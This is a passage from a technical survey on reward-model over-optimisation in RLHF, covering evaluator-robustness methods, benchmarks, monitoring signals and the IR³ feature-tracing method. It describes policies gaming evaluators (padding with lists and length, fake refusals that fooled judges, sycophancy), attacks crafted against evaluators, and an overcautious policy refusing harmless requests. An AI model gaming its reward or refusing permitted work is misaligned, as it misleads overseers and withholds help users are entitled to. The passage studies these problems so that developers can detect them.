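*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang and colleagues, January 2026) proposes R2M, which updates the evaluator at every training step. The evaluator receives both the text of a response and the policy's final-layer hidden states for that text. A small attention module extracts useful information from those states and mixes it into the evaluator's hidden state, and the linear head turns the result into a score. The mixture starts with the evaluator's hidden state alone and gradually gives more weight to the policy's.

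After each policy update, the method adjusts only the attention module and the head, using no new human judgments. In each group of responses to a prompt, it labels the highest-scoring response as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected, then applies the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term widens the gaps between scores within a group, because late in training the responses become so alike that their scores are nearly equal.

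On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instructions that corrects for length, the win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and from 21.9% to 24.8% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the Llama policy's win rate to 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. The method added little computation because the main network stays frozen.

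The evaluator's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. This is surprising because the evaluator learns from its own scores. If it mistakenly gives a bad response the highest score in a group, the procedure labels that response as preferred and trains the evaluator to score it even higher relative to the others. Huang and colleagues argue that the gap-widening term won't amplify noise, because random errors cancel on average. But consistent errors don't cancel, and the same paper describes an evaluator that made one by rewarding apologies. The experiments compare finished policies and don't follow a gold score past its peak, so they are better evidence that training improved than that the evaluator stays reliable under more optimisation.

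### Taking length out of the score

Other methods keep the same comparisons but change what the evaluator learns from them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed *ODIN* to counter evaluators' tendency to favour long responses. It puts two linear heads on one network and trains the sum of their scores to predict people's choices. Extra terms in the loss push one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length head and optimises the policy against the other.

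Suppose response A scores 1.0 on the quality head and 0.2 on the length head, while a longer response B scores 0.4 and 1.5. An ordinary evaluator would learn roughly the sum of the two and score B higher, 1.9 to 1.2. With the length head removed, A scores higher, 1.0 to 0.4. Chen and colleagues report that the quality score had almost no correlation with length and produced better policies. The extra head adds very little computation.

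However, the developer must know which bias to remove and measure it. Longer answers also deserve some of the credit they get for length. The policy can still exploit other biases, as it may have done when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

*InfoRM*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), doesn't require the developer to name the bias. It passes everything the head uses through an information bottleneck, a short, noisy code between the network and the head. The loss penalises the information in the code, so the code keeps a feature of the response only if that feature improves the predictions by enough to outweigh the penalty. Miao and colleagues report less over-optimisation with evaluators from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A bottleneck should work best against incidental details that help the evaluator memorise particular comparisons. It probably won't remove a shortcut that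 does predict the labels, as lists and length often do.

In a related method, *reWordBench* (2025) trains the evaluator on paraphrases and penalises it for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. Training this way also made the evaluator more robust to changes quite unlike paraphrasing, and an AI judge preferred the outputs it led to. The method needs another model to write the paraphrases, and an evaluator can avoid the penalty while giving a false response and its paraphrase the same high score.

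### Penalising dispersed scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace over-optimisation to the Bradley-Terry loss itself, which keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens. The head's weights hardly grow during training, so the network widens the gaps mainly by pushing hidden states further apart. Their lengths become very uneven, especially for unfamiliar responses, and extreme scores follow. The proposed fix adds one term to the loss:

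λ × (average score in the batch)².

Evaluators trained this way had much less dispersed hidden states and agreed better with a gold evaluator, including on prompts and response styles absent from their training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy's gold score rose throughout training with one of these evaluators, but stalled halfway through with an ordinary one.

It isn't obvious why this works. The formula involves only the batch average, although the paper describes the term as penalising each extreme score in proportion to its size. Scores of +10 and −10 average zero, so together they incur no penalty. The term directly fixes the arbitrary constant in the scores, and any effect on their spread must be indirect.

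On RM-Bench, a test of evaluators, the penalty exchanged one kind of accuracy for another:

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

This may be a good trade, since the benchmark's creators found that accuracy on hard pairs predicted how well a trained policy would do, while accuracy on easy pairs predicted almost nothing. The benefit to the policy was modest. The 7% gain in AlpacaEval win rate that Hong and colleagues report is relative, a rise from 8.41% to 9.02%. The larger change was in length, with responses 39% shorter than with the ordinary evaluator. The method adds almost no overhead.

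### Training on successful attacks

A policy under optimisation finds an evaluator's errors by accident. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for them on purpose and add them to the training data. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target evaluator scores above the starting model's average but that a second evaluator scores very low.
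2. Keep only the responses on which the two evaluators disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones.
3. Pair each with an ordinary response of above-average score, and label the ordinary one as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new evaluator from scratch, and attack it again.

After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. No person labels the new pairs, so the method depends on the attack being reliable enough that the ordinary response is nearly always better.

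The researchers also attacked three leading evaluators of the time, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the attacking response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. One evaluator gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, and another to long texts with gibberish in the middle. Even the largest still made such errors, giving high scores to responses without punctuation.

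In training on real preference data, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with an Adv-RM evaluator as with an ordinary one. In the test with a gold evaluator, the highest gold score was only slightly better, and the main benefit was that the policy kept that score as training continued. Accuracy on RewardBench, another test of evaluators, barely changed (84.0% against 83.3%), so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown most of the improvement.

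The experiments also help explain the mixed record of ensembles. Disagreement between two evaluators had almost no correlation with the gold score on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on the attacking policy's responses (−0.70). Disagreement is apparently a reliable sign of a bad response only when it is extreme, and penalising every small disagreement mostly adds noise.

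Two rounds took 672 hours of A100 time, compared with 224 for the standard procedure. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another. The method also can't find an error that both evaluators make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, so it detects obvious gibberish much more easily than a well-written list of false claims.

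### Bounding and centring the score

The cheapest change leaves the evaluator as it is and transforms its output. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt and pass the difference through the sigmoid function:

new score = σ(r(*y*) − r(reference)).

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the sigmoid of the response's score minus the reference's score is the predicted probability that a person would prefer the response. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, and the sigmoid keeps the result between 0 and 1. A response 1 point above the reference gets 0.73, one 3 points above gets 0.95, and one 10 points above gets 0.99995. The policy still gains a lot by overtaking the reference, but going from 3 points above it to 10 adds only 0.05, and those extra 7 points are quite likely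 to be an error.

Fu and colleagues report AlpacaEval 2 win rates at least five percentage points higher than those of competing methods. They found that one reference response per prompt was enough, and the only extra work is generating and scoring that response.

The transformation never changes the order of two responses to the same prompt, so a bad response that outscored a good one still does, and best-of-n picks the same response as before. With GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation would partly undo the compression. Bounding also doesn't correct errors of up to one or two points near the reference, where the sigmoid is steep, such as an undeserved half-point for a list.

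## Testing an evaluator and watching a training run

Researchers used gold scores to tune settings in many of the methods described so far. A developer without gold scores has to rely on indirect evidence to choose an evaluator and, later, to decide when to stop training. Some tests can rule out poor evaluators before training, and others can catch some kinds of over-optimisation during it, but no existing test can guarantee that an evaluator is safe to optimise against.

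### What accuracy benchmarks measure

The usual test is accuracy, which is how often the evaluator gives the better response the higher score in a fixed set of comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by offering four responses, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. A tie is a question with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The evaluator should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

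| Evaluator | Overall | Facts | Instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V2, 8B Llama version | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted to judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, original 8B Llama version | 73.1 | 69.9 | 42.5 | 62.8 | 93.3 |

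These scores date from 2025, and newer general-purpose models may well do better. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) still reported a score of 84.1 for the top trained evaluator, ahead of 82.3 for a newer system that judges by written criteria. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* listing covers 188 models and does not class the benchmark as saturated.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

The benchmark is a good guide to how well an evaluator performs in best-of-n. Malik and colleagues had 113 evaluators each pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between an evaluator's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

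An evaluator's benchmark score is a much weaker guide to how well it will work in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against 17 evaluators, from a starting model that averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests. Evaluators with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some high-scoring evaluators produced much worse policies, mostly because the evaluator and the policy came from different base models. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the top-scoring evaluator's recipe instead of downloading the evaluator itself. They kept the best saved version of each policy, so their results don't show how far quality would have fallen with more training.

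Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference between best-of-n and PPO in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten evaluators on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold evaluator for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, and evaluators of similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The most informative comparisons were between very good and middling responses for PPO, and between middling and poor responses for best-of-n. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further and so depends more on how the evaluator scores very good responses.

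People judged the policies in only one of these studies. For LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, nine evaluators picked preferred responses to 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each evaluator's picks to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. Users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which describes the experiment, reports that among the top evaluators, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with how well their policies did. This is a good reason not to choose between leading evaluators by a small difference in score, though nine evaluators are too few to show that higher accuracy does harm.

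### Which comparisons reveal over-optimisation

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked what a benchmark should look like if its purpose is to predict over-optimisation. They first measured over-optimisation directly for 14 public evaluators, running best-of-n with up to 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems. Correctness served as the true score. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the true and proxy scores and defined the degree of over-optimisation, γ, as

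γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true score's curve).

Suppose the true score follows *d*(1 − 0.2*d*), as in the earlier example, and the proxy score equals *d*. Up to n = 1,024, where *d* is about 2.44, the area between the curves is 0.96 and the area under the true curve is 2.00, so γ is 0.48, compared with zero for a perfect evaluator.

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per evaluator, so Kim and colleagues looked for a test that predicts it and needs less computation. They tried 16 designs. The table shows the share of the variation in γ (r²) that each of five designs explained when the policy was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

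| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One human-written solution | One from an early version of GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.21 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

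The first row shows the design used for the original RewardBench's mathematics questions, which predicts almost nothing. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so an evaluator's result could depend on whether it favoured longer or shorter solutions as much as on how well it judged the mathematics. The best designs removed such differences and tested each evaluator on mistakes from many models.

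But the designs that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting the quality of PPO policies. One design had an r² near 0.9 for γ but 0.74 for PPO, while the best designs for PPO exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as another case of Goodhart's law, and advise using γ to check a benchmark, not as a target for designing one. With only 14 evaluators, some of the differences between designs may also be due to chance. In a smaller test with nine evaluators, the approach worked for code, but the r² for safety was not significant.

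### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied score variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score for the same prompt. If the evaluator gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to produce, training has little basis for favouring one response over another.

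Suppose a policy gives responses A, B and C a third of the time each, and almost never produces gibberish. Two evaluators both score responses from −1 to 1.

| Response | True score | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 0.91 | 0.0 |
| C | 1 | 0.90 | 0.3 |
| Gibberish | −5 | −1 | −1 |

The first evaluator ranks everything correctly but uses nearly its whole scale to separate gibberish from the rest, so its variance over the policy's responses is only about 0.00007. The second ranks B and C in the wrong order but has a variance of 0.14. The advantages of A, B and C are +0.01, 0 and −0.01 under the first evaluator, and +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 under the second. For a policy with one adjustable weight per response, a small first step against the second evaluator raises the average true score 30 times as much as the same step against the first.

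Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true score by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this lower bound tenfold, however accurate the evaluator is. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would remove most of the difference in the example, but it would also magnify any noise in the first evaluator's scores.

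To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several evaluators, with the public evaluator ArmoRM as the gold one. They put all the scores on a common scale.

| Evaluator | Score variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
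| Trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold ranking with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold evaluator | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The evaluator with compressed scores improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. After one pass, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed evaluator, which the researchers built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

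High variance lets an evaluator train a policy quickly, but does not make it safe to optimise against. In longer runs, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public evaluators, training against the one with the highest variance raised that evaluator's score the most, but the gain did not carry over to the gold score because the evaluator was inaccurate. Which evaluator was best also depended on the policy, because the same evaluator can separate one model's responses well and another's poorly. A developer should therefore measure both accuracy and variance on responses from the policy they intend to train. Best-of-n depends only on how the evaluator ranks responses, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate evaluator is always the best choice for it.

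### Proxy score and divergence

The proxy score and the KL divergence are the easiest things to plot during training, but neither shows where the true score peaks. A developer who has already found the peak in a similar run can use divergence to stop the next run at the same distance. This works only if the evaluator, the policy and the training method stay much the same, since Gao and colleagues found that equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation across methods. If the proxy score rises suddenly with hardly any divergence, it is worth reading the responses, because a rare response with an enormous score can cause the jump. Slow over-optimisation doesn't produce a sudden rise like this.

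A levelling-off in training loss is also an unreliable sign that a run should be stopped. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shared computing cluster on which some runs over-optimised and others kept improving. Stopping runs when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the over-optimised runs and wrongly stopped 25% of the improving ones. Stopping them after two successive falls in an outside measure of quality caught 99% and wrongly stopped 1.5%.

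Zhang and colleagues trained no language models, and they gave the bad runs a clear peak followed by a decline, which makes the second rule look better than it would in practice. If quality is flat and the measurements contain only independent noise, any three consecutive measurements will be in falling order one time in six. The rule is still a sensible default if the developer saves earlier versions and has a good outside measure, though such a measure is hard to get.

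### Fresh human judgments

The most direct outside measure is to have people compare responses from successive versions of the policy with a fixed set of reference responses. Small declines are expensive to detect this way. Each version needs about 2,000 comparisons for a fall in the win rate from 60% to 57% to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Developers can afford that at a few points in a run, but not every 50 steps.

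People also miss errors they can't check, and may reward things that do them no good. The users who tried GPT-4o's sycophantic update before its release liked it. Developers can also tune a model to win human votes. Lambert describes in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* how Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with second place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models. The ranked model was an experimental version tuned for Arena voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model ranked far lower when it was added.

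The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing a reward model with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks as well as held-out human judgments. These tests catch only problems that somebody thought to test for.

### A second evaluator kept out of training

A cheaper substitute for people is a second evaluator that isn't used to train the policy. Lambert describes how Anthropic researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter evaluator on each half. They optimised the policy against one and scored its responses with both. When the training evaluator's score rises above the other's, the policy is exploiting errors that the other evaluator doesn't make.

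The gap between the two scores does not measure errors that both evaluators make. Write the training evaluator's score as T + S + E₁ and the held-out evaluator's as T + S + E₂, where T is the true score, S is the error they share, and E₁ and E₂ are the errors specific to each. When we subtract one score from the other, T and S cancel, leaving E₁ − E₂. The policy can therefore raise S by any amount without widening the gap.

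Suppose both evaluators score a response half a point higher when it contains a list, but an unnecessary list actually makes the response 0.2 points worse. If optimisation raises the share of responses with a list from 8% to 50%, roughly as it did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the added lists will raise both scores by 0.21 points and lower the true score by 0.08. The developer will see both curves rise and take the held-out one as confirmation that the policy is improving.

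Two evaluators trained on halves of one dataset are especially likely to share errors, because they have the same base model, labelers and kinds of prompt. Checking one against the other mainly detects errors that come from the limited sample of human comparisons. A held-out evaluator with different pretraining and data is better, and a panel of evaluators from several companies is better still. Even a panel may not be enough, since the policy that learned to write fake refusals fooled both its gold evaluator and GPT-4.1.

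The held-out score also becomes less trustworthy each time the developer uses it to choose a stopping point or a setting. Picking the best of 50 saved policies by that score is a small-scale form of best-of-n selection, and it favours policies that the held-out evaluator overrates. A fall in the score is therefore a good reason to stop training, but a rise is only weak evidence that the policy is improving.

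### Accuracy on current responses

A developer can also collect new labels for pairs of the policy's current responses and check how often the evaluator agrees with them. In Ono and colleagues' plain training runs, the evaluator's accuracy on such pairs fell towards chance. An old test set can't replace the new labels. The evaluator that Razin and colleagues trained only on other models' responses was 76% accurate on responses of that kind but 59% accurate on the policy's own.

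Low accuracy can be harmless, because a policy's responses become more alike as it improves, and an evaluator doesn't need to rank two equally good answers. High accuracy can also hide a problem. If every response now opens with flattery, comparing them can't show whether the evaluator favours flattery, and it may still rank the rest of the text accurately. Including some of the starting model's responses in the comparisons would expose the problem.

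### Gradient norm, length and hidden states

The norm of the training gradient is one signal that needs no labels. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, it was small when the evaluator was accurate. It does not detect broad errors without sharp changes in score. The work on score variance suggests another limitation, since the gradient is also small when the evaluator gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, whether or not it ranks them correctly.

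Response length is easy to track, and tracking it can reveal one of the most common exploits. But length can also increase because the answers are better, or because GRPO's averaging lengthens wrong answers independently of the evaluator. Steady length doesn't rule out other problems, since Lamparth and colleagues' policies became overconfident after a penalty had shortened their responses. Counts of lists, apologies, refusals and repeated openings can reveal a few more problems. They work best when someone also reads a sample of responses, because a count can only track a feature that somebody has already noticed.

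The policy's hidden states may give an earlier warning. Huang and colleagues, who built the evaluator that reads those states, compared eight over-optimised responses with eight normal ones and found clear differences. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy. That policy had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty, but GPT-4 was the judge, so any exploit that also fooled GPT-4 would have counted as an improvement.

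### Tracing a rewarded feature with IR³

If a finished policy has an odd habit, the developer may want to know whether training rewarded it. If the developer has access to the reward scores, the simplest method is to compare the scores of responses that show the habit with the scores of responses that don't, as OpenAI did in its goblin audit. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method for someone who can only sample from the starting model and the finished policy.

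It begins with a guessing game. For each prompt, the researchers take one response from the finished policy and four from the starting model, then train a new network to give each response a score *s* from which to guess the odd one out:

P(response *i* came from the finished policy) = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*s*ⱼ).

If the finished policy's response scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability is 7.4/11.4, or 65%. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability for each response is proportional to π(*y*)/π₀(*y*), which is how many times more likely training has made it. At the KL-penalised optimum, that ratio is e^(r(*y*)/β)/Z, and Z is the same for all five responses. The best possible *s* is therefore the original evaluator's score divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. DPO relies on the same relationship, but this method puts the score in a separate network that researchers can examine.

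The next step is to break the score into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The autoencoder processes the last hidden state before the score. The score is linear in that hidden state, so each active feature raises or lowers the score by a definite amount.

The researchers find suspicious features by comparing these amounts on known examples of reward hacking with the amounts on ordinary responses. The method flags any feature that adds more than two standard deviations above its usual amount on the hacked examples. If a feature usually adds 0.1 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 on the hacked examples, it is three standard deviations above normal and the method flags it. A feature that adds 1.5 on hacked examples but usually adds 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5,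 is treated as a normal part of the score. GPT-4o then describes what the texts that activate each flagged feature have in common.

The method flagged 22 features on a policy with a length bias. Eight related to wordy elaboration, six to restatement, five to unnecessary caveats and three to padding with lists. On an overcautious policy, it flagged 19 features, which covered refusal phrases, hedging and mentions of safety.

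Beigi and colleagues checked the reconstruction by training policies against five evaluators whose scores they knew. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The flagged features also helped identify hacked responses. In pairs of one hacked and one clean response, the total contribution of these features was larger for the hacked one 86–91% of the time, compared with 68–72% for the proxy score. For the length bias, length alone identified the hacked response 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the method.

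The researchers then retrained the overcautious policy with a penalty on the flagged features. It refused 8.2% of harmless requests, down from 23.4%, and still refused about 91% of harmful ones.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of a hack to flag it, so it is better suited to explaining a known problem than to discovering a new one. It also reconstructs what changed during training, which is not always what the evaluator rewarded. If GRPO's averaging made responses longer, the reconstructed score would favour length even if length had no effect on the evaluator's scores. And if the starting model already had the habit and training left it unchanged, the method would miss it because the two sets of responses would not differ in that respect.
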